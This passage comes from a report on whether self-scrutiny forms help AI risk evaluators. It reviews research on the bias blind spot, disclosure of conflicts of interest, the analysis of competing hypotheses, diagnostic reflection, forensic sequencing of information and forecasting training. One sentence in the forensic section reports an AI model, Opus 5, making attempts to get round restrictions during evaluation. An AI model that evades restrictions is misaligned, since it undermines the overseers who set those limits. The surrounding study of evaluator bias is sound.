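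Intelligence does not protect people from the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found in two studies that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. However, they relied on self-reported college admission test scores. A later study of other biases also found no such link. Mandel and colleagues tested participants' reasoning directly and again found a positive correlation between ability and blind spot size, of 0.20 in both experiments, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in blind spot size. The correlation arose because more able participants rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment, but because they rated others as more biased in the second.

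For evaluators, it matters more whether people who admit to bias are less biased. West and colleagues found that people without the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, were no better at avoiding the classic biases. Mandel and colleagues tested this with six tasks that measured bias directly, including anchoring and judging a decision by its outcome. The size of the blind spot was related to performance on only one task, which measured the halo effect (letting one good quality colour the assessment of others), and there people with larger blind spots were slightly less biased. Someone who admits to bias in a background statement is therefore not obviously a safer judge than someone who claims to be objective.

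### When people feel objective

A background statement could do harm if it makes its writer feel that the problem is solved. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested a related idea in *I think it, therefore it's true* (2007). Participants assessed an applicant with either a man's or a woman's name for a stereotypically male job. Some first answered questions that led them to affirm that they were rational and objective. This increased discrimination against the woman, particularly among participants who believed in gender stereotypes or had been subtly prompted to think of them. Uhlmann and Cohen suggest that when people feel objective, they trust whatever comes to mind, including their prejudices.

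Psychologists have often failed to reproduce the effects of subtle prompts on behaviour, so that part of the finding deserves less weight. The participants also affirmed their objectivity without examining it, whereas someone writing a background statement is asked to name possible sources of bias. The experiment more closely resembles a form that ends with a declaration such as "I have considered my biases and judged the evidence on its merits". There is little reason to include such a declaration, because nearly everyone would sign it.

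*Constructed Criteria* (2005), an earlier paper by the same two psychologists, suggests a more useful approach. When participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief, they tended to decide that the job needed whatever qualifications the man had. Discrimination disappeared when they committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex, and they did not have to recognise their prejudice for this to work. An AI evaluator could similarly write down what result would justify a "low" rating before seeing how a model performed. The second step of the form, listing assumptions before choosing a number, follows the same reasoning but commits the evaluator to less.

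### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change what people are willing to say. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using jars of coins worth about $18 on average. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

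Advisers who earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did, so disclosure doubled the gap between honest and conflicted advice. Estimators who knew about the conflict distrusted the advice more and guessed about $6 below it, compared with about $3 for those who didn't know. But the advice they received was $4 higher, so their guesses were still more than a dollar higher than those of estimators who didn't know.

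Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may feel that a warned listener has less claim to honest advice. They may also exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. The second reason could apply to an evaluator whose employer sells tests to developers. If the evaluator expects readers to distrust a reassuring verdict, they may word it more strongly than the evidence allows. An outside critic known for alarm about AI has the same incentive to overstate a warning.

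These students were advising strangers about coins, had no reputation to protect, and knew exactly how they would be paid for their advice. Later work by Loewenstein and Sunita Sah found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), they let advisers choose whether to avoid a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often, so that they had none to report. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure made advice less biased where professional norms clearly put the client first, as in medicine, but could make it more biased where those norms were weaker.

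The effect therefore seems to depend on the adviser's other options and on whom they feel responsible to. An evaluator who can hand a case to a colleague may respond to a disclosure rule by doing so. A company's own safety staff cannot avoid working for the company, so their position is more like that of the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, although unlike those students they have professional reputations.

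### The dispute over positionality statements

Social scientists disagree about the value of a similar practice, the positionality statement. The case for it draws on feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway argued that everyone observes from some position, and that people who hide theirs cannot be held to account for how it shaped what they saw. On this view, acknowledging a limited perspective makes a claim more objective because other people can then question it.

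The philosopher Sandra Harding developed the related idea of "strong objectivity". Scientists check one another's work, but these checks miss assumptions that everyone in a field shares. Harding therefore wanted researchers to examine themselves as critically as the things they study, and to start some of their questions from the lives of people the field had left out. This addresses shared error in the forecasts of AI progress. But much of her remedy depends on involving other people, which researchers do not do by writing a paragraph about their own backgrounds.

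Jukka Savolainen and colleagues argued against positionality statements in *Positionality and Its Problems* (2023). Their main objection is that if a researcher's background distorts their view of the data, it can also distort their view of themselves, so the statement will contain whatever the researcher finds relevant, flattering or safe. They add that science does not rely on individual researchers being unbiased, because it corrects errors through criticism, replication and competition between people with different views. They also worry that these statements encourage readers to judge a claim by who made it, and that they conflict with practices such as anonymous peer review.

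The first objection closely fits the experiments on the blind spot, and writers sympathetic to Haraway had raised it long before. Haraway denied that people have direct access to who they are. The geographer Gillian Rose, in *Situating knowledges* (1997), argued that researchers who try to make their own position fully transparent are bound to fail, because they would need the all-seeing view that Haraway had rejected. Supporters of reflexivity, the practice of examining one's own part in the research, can accept this and still defend a more modest version, as Michelle Jamieson, Gisela Govaart and Madeleine Pownall do in *Reflexivity in quantitative research* (2023). They treat reflexivity as a habit to keep up throughout a project, from choosing the question to interpreting the results, and the written statement as only one product of it.

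The argument that science corrects itself is weaker for AI risk than for ordinary research. Other scientists can reanalyse a published dataset years later, but a developer's verdict on a model may rest on internal evidence that outsiders cannot see, and the company may release the model within days. Anonymous review is hardly possible either, because readers of a system card know who wrote it. Readers may still judge claims by their authors, however. Someone who learns that an evaluator has long campaigned for a pause in AI development may stop reading the argument.

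### Correcting the writer or informing the reader

Much of this dispute mixes two possible uses of a statement. The writer may hope that reflecting on their background will improve their judgement, while readers may want to know how far to trust that judgement, even if writing the statement did not change it.

The experiments give little support to the first use. People tend to notice influences that they felt or consciously considered, and admitting to bias in general has little to do with being unbiased. Professional experience does not seem to solve this. Whitehead and Curtis (2022), in *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts*, conclude from earlier research that experts do not correct their own biases, even when someone else points them out. They describe a study of groundwater models for a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. Seven experts learned about overconfidence,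 anchoring and availability (relying on what comes easily to mind) before giving their judgements, but they still disagreed widely. The organisers saw no sign of overconfidence but could not tell whether the other two biases had affected the answers. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

The second use does not require self-insight, because a person's employer and specialism are matters of fact. Whitehead and Curtis describe a study in which such facts predicted mistakes. Geologists created an artificial picture of underground rock from a model whose structure they knew, and asked 412 people to interpret it. Participants ranged from master's students to specialists with more than 15 years' experience. Only 21% identified the right geological setting, and their answers tended to match their own fields. For example, a participant who studied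 salt formations interpreted the picture as a body of salt, and one with long experience of a particular type of fault identified only that type.

A reader who knew each person's specialism could have guessed what that person was likely to see too often. This is better evidence for background statements than anything from the surveys of AI risk, where nobody knows the right answer. But it does not show that such statements help, because the study did not test whether readers who knew the specialisms would have reached better conclusions. The participants also had to give a single interpretation without the background information they would normally have, which probably made them rely more on habit.

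Readers seem to benefit less from a writer's reflections than from such facts. In the bogus-test experiment, Pronin and Kugler played half of the observers recordings of the test-takers thinking aloud. These observers saw as much bias as the other half did. Distrust probably does not explain this, because when the researchers asked new observers about the recorded thoughts, most considered them genuine. The observers evidently gave more weight to the test-takers' actions than to their thoughts. By analogy, an evaluator's statement that they searched for bias and found none should not reassure a reader much, but a record of the evaluator's earlier verdicts might.

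Even a reader with the right facts has to decide how much to adjust, and the estimators in the coin experiment adjusted too little. In the earlier example, the biologist had publicly called fears of AI-assisted pathogens exaggerated and first put the risk at 1%. The statement gives a reader some reason to suspect that this estimate is too low, but no way to tell whether to raise it to 2% or 10%. Past forecasts would be more informative. If the biologist had given similar events an average probability of 10%, and 20% of them had happened, a reader would have grounds for roughly doubling the next such forecast.

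Looking at their own record can also help people judge more accurately. Pronin describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which students predicted when they would finish their work. The students were usually too optimistic because they thought about their good intentions. They predicted other people's finishing times more accurately. When the researchers told them to think about how long similar work had taken them before, their predictions improved. Most AI evaluators do not yet have a comparable record to consult, and would have to build one from forecasts that resolve soon.

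## Trials in other professions

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or online volunteers on low-stakes questions. Intelligence analysts, doctors, forensic assessors and forecasters have tried similar methods on work closer to an AI evaluator's. The results vary a good deal by field.

### Intelligence analysis

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the US Congress passed a law in 2004 that required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques. These are step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and reduce bias. One of them, the key assumptions check, closely resembles the second step of the self-scrutiny form. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of a method in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, describes four steps:

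1. Write down the current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion needs, and say what information would cast doubt on them.

The summary illustrates the method with the sniper attacks that killed ten people around Washington in October 2002. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but the killers were a black man and a black teenager in a blue car. Listing the assumptions might have shown investigators how little evidence they had for the van. However, the example doesn't test the method, because whoever chose it already knew who the snipers were.

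There is little evidence on whether structured analytic techniques work in practice. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) note in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies had hardly evaluated them. In a pilot review, they found that reports using the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, but they did not measure the reports' accuracy. In a survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, described in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, one in three said they never used the techniques.

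Researchers have paid more attention to another technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed it to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and looking only for support. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
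3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, for example from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish between the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
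6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical pieces of evidence.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future observations that would support or contradict it.

The fifth step can give strange results. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, giving it ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B first because B's negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2, although hardly anything supports B. Ignoring support makes sense for a universal claim such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but intelligence analysts and people who assess AI models seldom judge claims of that kind.

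### A test with 50 analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation with an average of 14 months' experience as analysts. They randomly assigned half to receive half a day's training in ACH and then use it on a task. The other half did the same task before their training, using any method they liked.

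The analysts had to work out which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They also had 12 clues about him, such as his age and languages, and knew how common each was in each tribe. The correct method is to multiply each tribe's share of the population by the probability of each clue in that tribe, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%. If the clues are independent within each tribe, the probability that he belongs to the Conda is 46%, the Dengo 31%, the Bango 15% and the Acanda 8%.

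After writing out their analysis, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The research team examined these probabilities in a separate article, and the table combines the two sets of results. Where a total is below 25, the researchers could not assess the remaining analysts on that measure.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
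| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Applied their own scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per tribe (percentage points) | 26 | 21 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough but no more accurate. The group without ACH had a lower average error, though the difference could have been due to chance. Both groups chose the right tribe only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

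The ACH group lost accuracy by following a procedure that left out the population shares. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and gave the shares as probabilities would have had an average error of 9.5 points, less than half that of either group, even though they would have wrongly named the Dengo as the most likely tribe. An evaluator who fills in a detailed form about one AI model could similarly forget to ask how often models of that kind have caused trouble.

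ACH did help analysts judge how useful each clue was, but not how to combine the clues. The ACH group's usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But within the ACH group, analysts who rated the clues better were not noticeably more accurate.

The analysts often departed from the method. Only five of the 25 counted inconsistent evidence alone, as the fifth step requires, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Dhami and colleagues consider counting both an improvement because it wastes less information. Organisations change the rule too. The British defence ministry tells analysts in its handbook to score how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true and add up the scores. The National Academies in the US describe ACH as a tally of the evidence consistent with each hypothesis.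 The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH as organisations teach it than of the method as designed.

Participants in a study of criminal evidence also failed to apply ACH properly, according to *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020). They favoured evidence that cleared the suspect whether or not they used the method, so they showed none of the bias towards guilt that ACH was supposed to correct.

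When colleagues suggested in 2010 that someone should test ACH, Heuer replied that he would be inclined to trust his common sense over any test that didn't replicate exactly how intelligence agencies use the method. The tribe task is tidier than real intelligence work, where evidence may be missing, ambiguous or deliberately misleading. But Dhami and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on an easier problem should succeed in that work.

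Their argument is strong for the steps that weigh evidence but weaker for the first step, generating hypotheses, because the task supplied all four. All of the untrained analysts and 23 of the 25 trained ones identified them, so the task could not test whether ACH helps people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. The broader range of outcomes in the reports that Artner and colleagues reviewed suggests structured techniques may help with this. Such help may be more valuable to an AI evaluator than help with weighing evidence, because the evaluator has to imagine how a new kind of system could cause harm.

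Simple arithmetic reduced the errors more than ACH did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. The adjustment reduced the error of randomly generated probabilities by about as much, because it removes an inconsistency without adding insight. When the researchers also averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61%. The adjustment takes seconds, while the analysts had spent half a day learning ACH, which left the inconsistency in place.

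### Overcorrection and noise

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2018) that these techniques treat each bias as something to reduce, when most biases have an opposite. A warning against overconfidence can make people underconfident, and an analyst warned against sticking to old beliefs may overreact to new evidence.

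Overcorrection is a concern because analysts are not always overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian strategic intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. If analysts say 80% for events that happen 90% of the time, those forecasts add 0.1² = 0.01 to the reliability term of their Brier score. If a warning about overconfidence then lowers the forecasts to 70%, they add 0.2² = 0.04. Prompting evaluators of AI models to widen their ranges could have the same effect.

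ACH is also criticised as a source of noise because, despite looking standardised, it leaves many decisions to the analyst, including what "consistent" means. One analyst might take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In the experiment, 75% of the Acanda wore traditional clothing, so a man's traditional clothing is consistent with his being Acanda in the first sense. But the Acanda were only 5% of the population, so he might still be very unlikely to be one. Two analysts who agree about all the facts could therefore enter opposite ratings in the same cell.

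Following steps in a fixed order may also be of limited help. A web-based experiment compared unaided reasoning, an ordered technique and a more flexible one, and found that the flexible technique produced the best reasoning. Reasoning quality is not the same as accuracy, but the result is evidence against assuming that a set order makes people think better.

Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, defends structured techniques on other grounds. Even if they improve accuracy only modestly, he argues, they make reasoning transparent and leave a record that others can review and learn from. That would matter for AI risk verdicts that outsiders cannot otherwise check. However, in the British experiment, nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached final conclusions that did not match their own tables, so their records would have misled a reviewer about how they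 reached their answers. Among the analysts who did not use ACH, the researchers could check the reasoning of 16, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched it.

Such records may also raise confidence without justification. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells US military analysts that the more techniques they use, the more confidence they will have in their assessments, and presents this as an advantage. It is an advantage if the techniques make the assessments more accurate, but otherwise the extra confidence is the harm described in the third hypothesis about the self-scrutiny form.

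### Medical diagnosis

In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested a form of self-scrutiny that focuses on the case being diagnosed. Thirty-six doctors in specialist training in the Netherlands first judged whether the diagnoses given for six written cases were right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different correct diagnoses. The researchers expected the earlier diagnoses to come to mind and mislead the doctors.

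The doctors in their second year of training were misled, scoring 1.55 out of 4 on the misleading cases and 2.19 on the others. First-year doctors were not misled, possibly because they relied less on recognising familiar patterns.

The doctors then went back to the misleading cases for a structured reflection. They wrote down their first diagnosis and listed the findings that supported it, the findings that contradicted it, and the expected findings that were absent. They named other diagnoses they would consider if the first were wrong, did the same for each, and ranked them all. The second-year doctors' score rose from 1.55 to 2.03, most of the way to their score on the ordinary cases.

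This is encouraging because the doctors were diagnosing within their own field and the reflection corrected a bias that the researchers had induced. But every doctor had already diagnosed the same cases quickly before reflecting on them, so some of the gain may have come from a slower second look. A comparison group that reread the cases without instructions would have shown how much the structure added.

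Training doctors to spot their own biases has worked less well. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues report a controlled trial with 191 senior medical students in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014). Some of the students had a tutorial on how to recognise and counter two biases: the tendency to stop looking after finding a first abnormality, and the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. The trained students made about as many errors as the others on computer-based cases designed to provoke these biases.

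Checklist trials show a similar contrast. Taro Shimizu and colleagues (2013) gave medical students either a list of possible diagnoses for the patient's symptoms or a general checklist for avoiding bias. The list improved their performance on difficult cases, but the general checklist did not. John Ely and Mark Graber (2015) tested checklists with doctors seeing real patients and found no significant reduction in diagnostic errors, though their pilot trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

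In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (2013), Matthew Sibbald and colleagues had doctors in training examine a simulator that reproduced the signs of heart disease, make a diagnosis, and then check it with a checklist. The checklist helped those who could examine the simulator again, but not those who had to rely on memory. This suggests that the benefit of a checklist may depend on being able to return to the evidence, since a doctor who missed a heart murmur may hear it on a second examination but cannot recover it by thinking harder.

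Spotting a bias is also harder than correcting a specific oversight. A doctor who has been warned about settling on a diagnosis too early must still recognise when the warning applies, and a premature conclusion feels much like a justified one. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked 37 doctors with an interest in diagnostic error to identify biases in written accounts of how other doctors had diagnosed patients. The 37 doctors found about twice as many biases when the outcome suggested that the diagnosis had been wrong, even though the reasoning described was the same, and they rarely agreed on which biases were present. If people need to know the outcome to recognise a bias, doctors cannot be expected to recognise one while they are still making the diagnosis.

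A doctor who asks what doesn't fit the diagnosis avoids this problem, because they don't have to know which bias is at work, or whether there is one. The answer is often in the patient's notes. An AI evaluator could similarly reread the test transcripts for behaviour that the verdict "low risk" does not explain. That could reveal an overlooked incident, but not a danger that the tests were never designed to find.

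People who return to the evidence do not always change their minds. Whitehead and Curtis describe a study in which six geologists marked the top of an underground reservoir on an image, then received much more data and marked it again. Most made small changes and two made none, even though they disagreed widely with one another in places. Giving people more evidence may therefore achieve little unless they have to say how it affects their answer. In another study, geologists were more likely to interpret an image correctly if they considered how the structures they had drawn could have formed over time. Like the doctors who searched for absent findings, these geologists tested an answer against what else would have to be true.

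### Forensic assessment

Psychologists and psychiatrists who assess defendants for the courts make judgements that resemble judgements of AI risk. They may be asked whether someone is fit to stand trial or likely to be violent in future. They combine test scores with interviews and records, usually for a paying client, and others act on their conclusions.

Many forensic psychologists think they can control their own bias. For *Forensic psychologists' perceptions of bias and potential correction strategies in forensic mental health evaluations* (2016), Tess Neal and Stanley Brodsky interviewed 20 forensic psychologists and surveyed another 351. The psychologists considered themselves less vulnerable to bias than their colleagues, a common pattern called the bias blind spot. They described 25 ways of countering bias, including careful investigation of all the relevant data and introspection,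 which has much less support.

*Cognitive bias in forensic mental health assessment* (Patricia Zapf and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,099 assessors and found that 87% thought people could reduce the effect of their prior beliefs and expectations by consciously trying to set them aside. Assessors trained about bias were more likely to see it as a concern, and more experienced assessors were less likely to. These were differences in opinion, so they do not show that the trained assessors' work was less biased.

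*A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) concludes that self-awareness is not enough and that assessors need external safeguards. It draws on the work of Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies forensic experts. Dror lists six mistaken beliefs that keep experts from protecting themselves against bias, including that it affects only dishonest or incompetent people, that technology removes it, and that willpower can overcome it.

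An employer can influence risk judgements even when the assessor is trying to be fair. DiCiro and Sreenivasan describe a study by Daniel Murrie and colleagues in which psychologists and psychiatrists scored offenders' files with standard risk instruments. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues assigned the sides at random, so the difference cannot have come from prosecutors choosing stricter experts. AI evaluators also work for organisations with an interest in the verdict, and this experiment is better evidence of how that can affect their judgements than any survey of their opinions.

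Irrelevant information can affect experts as well. Dror and colleagues (2006) showed each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier in a real case, but told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer declared a match. The sample was tiny, but those four contradicted their own earlier judgements of the same prints.

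Dror's main remedy is to control when the expert receives each piece of information, a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. Otherwise, the suspect's print might influence what the examiner sees in a smudged mark. The examiner may revise the first record later, but the changes remain visible. An expanded version for other kinds of forensic work ranks information by its relevance, objectivity and potential to introduce bias, and experts see the most relevant and objective material first.

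Unlike a background statement, sequencing the information that experts receive works even if they cannot recognise their own biases. An examiner who has not yet heard that a witness identified the suspect cannot be influenced by that identification. However, the evidence that irrelevant information sways experts is stronger than the evidence that sequencing improves their final accuracy, and sequencing cannot remove biases that an expert brings to every case.

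Withholding potentially biasing information is harder in mental health assessments than in fingerprint examinations. A fingerprint examiner never needs to know about a confession, but a psychiatrist may need the defendant's criminal record, even though it is likely to bias the rest of the assessment. Someone other than the assessor also has to decide what to withhold, and that person may be biased too.

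AI organisations could adopt parts of the method with little extra work. An evaluator could read the test results and record a judgement before seeing the previous model's label, the developer's proposed verdict or a colleague's opinion. For the Opus 5 verdict, this would have meant judging the model's attempts to get round restrictions before learning that earlier models had received "very low". The evaluator would still need to know how people would use the model and what safeguards it had, because these affect the risk.

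### Forecasting and training games

The clearest improvements in accuracy come from forecasting tournaments. According to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), these grew out of a 2011 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, which called on intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' probabilities. In response, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, set up a competition in forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers and tested ways of improving their forecasts.

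*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) reports results from the first two years of a tournament in which Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The probability training explained common biases and taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates where they had them. Both this training and working in teams improved calibration and resolution, so the gain did not come from giving every event a similar probability.

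*Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Chang, Mellers and others, covers four years of the tournament. The training took less than an hour, yet it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. For comparison, version (a) of the 100 calls was an 8% improvement. The effect is modest but useful, and it was consistent over the years. Forecasters answered questions for months after each session.

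By then the training covered ten guidelines. Some resemble self-scrutiny, such as considering other perspectives and reviewing past forecasts to see what went wrong. Others are forecasting methods, such as finding comparable past events, using statistical models and updating when news arrives. Forecasters received all ten together, so the overall result cannot show how much the self-critical parts contributed. The benefit may have come from the comparison with past events, in which case a self-scrutiny form based on these trials might not work without it.

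The government agency behind the tournament also funded video games designed to reduce bias. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested them in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). In one game, players search for a missing neighbour and repeatedly make judgements that invite errors, such as looking only for evidence that supports their first suspicion. After each episode, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their choices were and gives them more practice. A comparison group watched a training video on the same biases.

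Across two experiments, the games reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% after two months or more. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both times. These percentages are not comparable with the improvements in Brier scores, because the researchers used questions written to measure how strongly people showed particular biases. A person could show less bias on such a test and still make poor forecasts.

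Some of the training seems to carry over to other tasks. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave business students one of the games either before or after a case exercise modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know the exercise was connected to the game. Those who had already played it were less likely to choose the initial favourite, which was the worse option. Who trained first depended on the course timetable, so the trial was not fully randomised, but the exercise is closer to professional work than a bias questionnaire is.

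The games succeeded at teaching people about biases where the tutorial for medical students had failed. This may be partly because the studies used different measures. The players also repeatedly made mistakes and saw the results immediately, while the students mainly learned the names of the mistakes.

### Finding out who was right

Forecasters in a tournament learn the outcome of every question and receive a score. Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right, but not always, because some patients recover on their own or see another doctor. Intelligence analysts may find out what happened, but few agencies score their forecasts. Forensic assessors rarely learn whether their judgements were right, and DiCiro and Sreenivasan say many work in "feedback vacuums" after training.

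The evidence for self-scrutiny is strongest in fields with the best feedback, but feedback alone cannot explain this. The untrained forecasters in the tournament also saw their scores, so the difference between the groups came from the training. *Developing expert political judgment* found that practice improved accuracy largely independently of the training. Researchers can also detect an improvement more easily in fields with good feedback. A method that helped forensic assessors just as much might go unnoticed, because nobody knows the right answers.

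Feedback could still help training by showing people which lessons to use. Forecasters who hear that people are usually overconfident can check their scores to see whether they are too, but analysts without scores can only guess, and they risk the overcorrection that Chang and colleagues describe. Mandel (2019) urges caution about the related claim that a prediction market run by US intelligence agencies was more accurate than traditional analysis. Analysts who trade on the market learn how accurate they were, so any advantage might come from this feedback as much as from pooling many opinions.

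In some professions, a judgement determines whether anyone can find out if it was right. If an assessor calls a defendant dangerous and the court keeps the person in custody, nobody learns whether the person would have attacked someone. If the assessor says the risk is low and the released defendant commits a violent crime, the case becomes widely known. DiCiro and Sreenivasan warn that one such case may lead an assessor to overestimate the risk of violence in later ones. Even an assessor who learned perfectly from the known outcomes would be biased, because unnecessary detentions never come to light.

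AI evaluation most closely resembles forensic assessment when the verdict concerns catastrophic harm. Nobody learns whether a model that was held back, or a defendant kept in custody, would have caused harm. But AI evaluators have less past evidence to rely on. Violence by released offenders is common enough for researchers to collect statistics on it, and the people assessed today are much like those assessed ten years ago, whereas a new AI model may differ greatly from its predecessor from a few months earlier.

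Some of an evaluator's other judgements, such as how well a model will do on a test or whether a safeguard will withstand a determined attacker, are more like those in a forecasting tournament, because the answers often arrive within weeks. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro argue for combining forecasting methods with structured techniques in intelligence work. Scoring AI evaluators' forecasts would at least show whether they tend to overrate or underrate models, which they need to know before choosing a technique to correct the bias.

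## Studies of people who judge AI systems

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a test of the background statement. The researchers asked 30 crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, to say how their own backgrounds affected their ratings of text. The researchers call this reflexive annotating. AI developers pay such workers to rate text, then use the ratings to train language models to behave as people want. In this study, the workers rated the fairness of two short texts, not the risk of an AI model.

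### Reflexive annotating

The researchers adapted a tool that social scientists use to examine their own position. Each worker followed these steps:

1. State your ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. Note how each of these has helped or hindered you, for example at work or in relationships.
3. Read a text and rate its fairness intuitively.
4. Read it again, highlight the passages that seemed fair or unfair, tag each with the parts of your identity that shaped your view, and explain briefly.

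Workers did the last two steps twice, once for a secretary job advertisement and once for a beauty product advertisement. The researchers had filled both with cues about discrimination. The whole task took 32 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 67. Workers earned £9 an hour, so the average cost was about £2.40 per text.

Several workers acknowledged limits to their understanding. One white man wrote that he sometimes struggled to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities, and a black woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. Another woman rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on rereading that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. Self-scrutiny is supposed to produce corrections like hers, but she may have made this one simply because she reread the text passage by passage.

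The relevant part of a worker's identity changed with the text. One worker tagged her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement. A background statement that an evaluator writes once and attaches to every report could therefore miss what matters in a particular case. But the tags were not always reliable. One worker objected that the beauty advertisement excluded people on low incomes, but tagged the passage with her gender. Others wrote almost nothing, and one wrote only "Women".

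The task upset some people. A man recalled painful childhood memories of trying to fit in, a white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another woman was uneasy until she learned that the recruitment platform would not share her data. Arzberger and colleagues think that some workers held back to protect themselves and that others gave answers they thought would look good. The evidence of distress comes partly from interviews with five volunteers, who may have found the task more rewarding than the other 25 did.

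These results cannot show whether the workers became better calibrated. The workers gave no probabilities, and nobody knows the correct fairness rating for an advertisement. The study also had no comparison group that reread the texts without answering questions about identity. Even the first ratings are not a clean baseline, because the workers had already thought about their ethnicity, gender and ability.

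Arzberger and colleagues regard a worker's perspective as information that developers should keep, so they did not try to remove bias. Their study therefore bears mainly on what readers learn from a positionality statement, which is one side of the dispute over these statements. Evaluators of AI risk would also need different questions. The form offered tags such as class, religion and native language, and the researchers found that fixed labels sometimes hid things the workers considered important, including their professional backgrounds. An evaluator's training and employer probably matter more to a risk judgement than most of these tags.

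### Confidence when an AI model gives advice

Other experiments use tasks with correct answers. In 2024, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of calibrating people's confidence before they made decisions with help from an AI system: considering why the opposite answer might be right, thinking of the answer as a bet, and getting feedback on their calibration. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that all three improved calibration and that the feedback also improved joint performance with the AI. But better calibration was not enough to make people rely on the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

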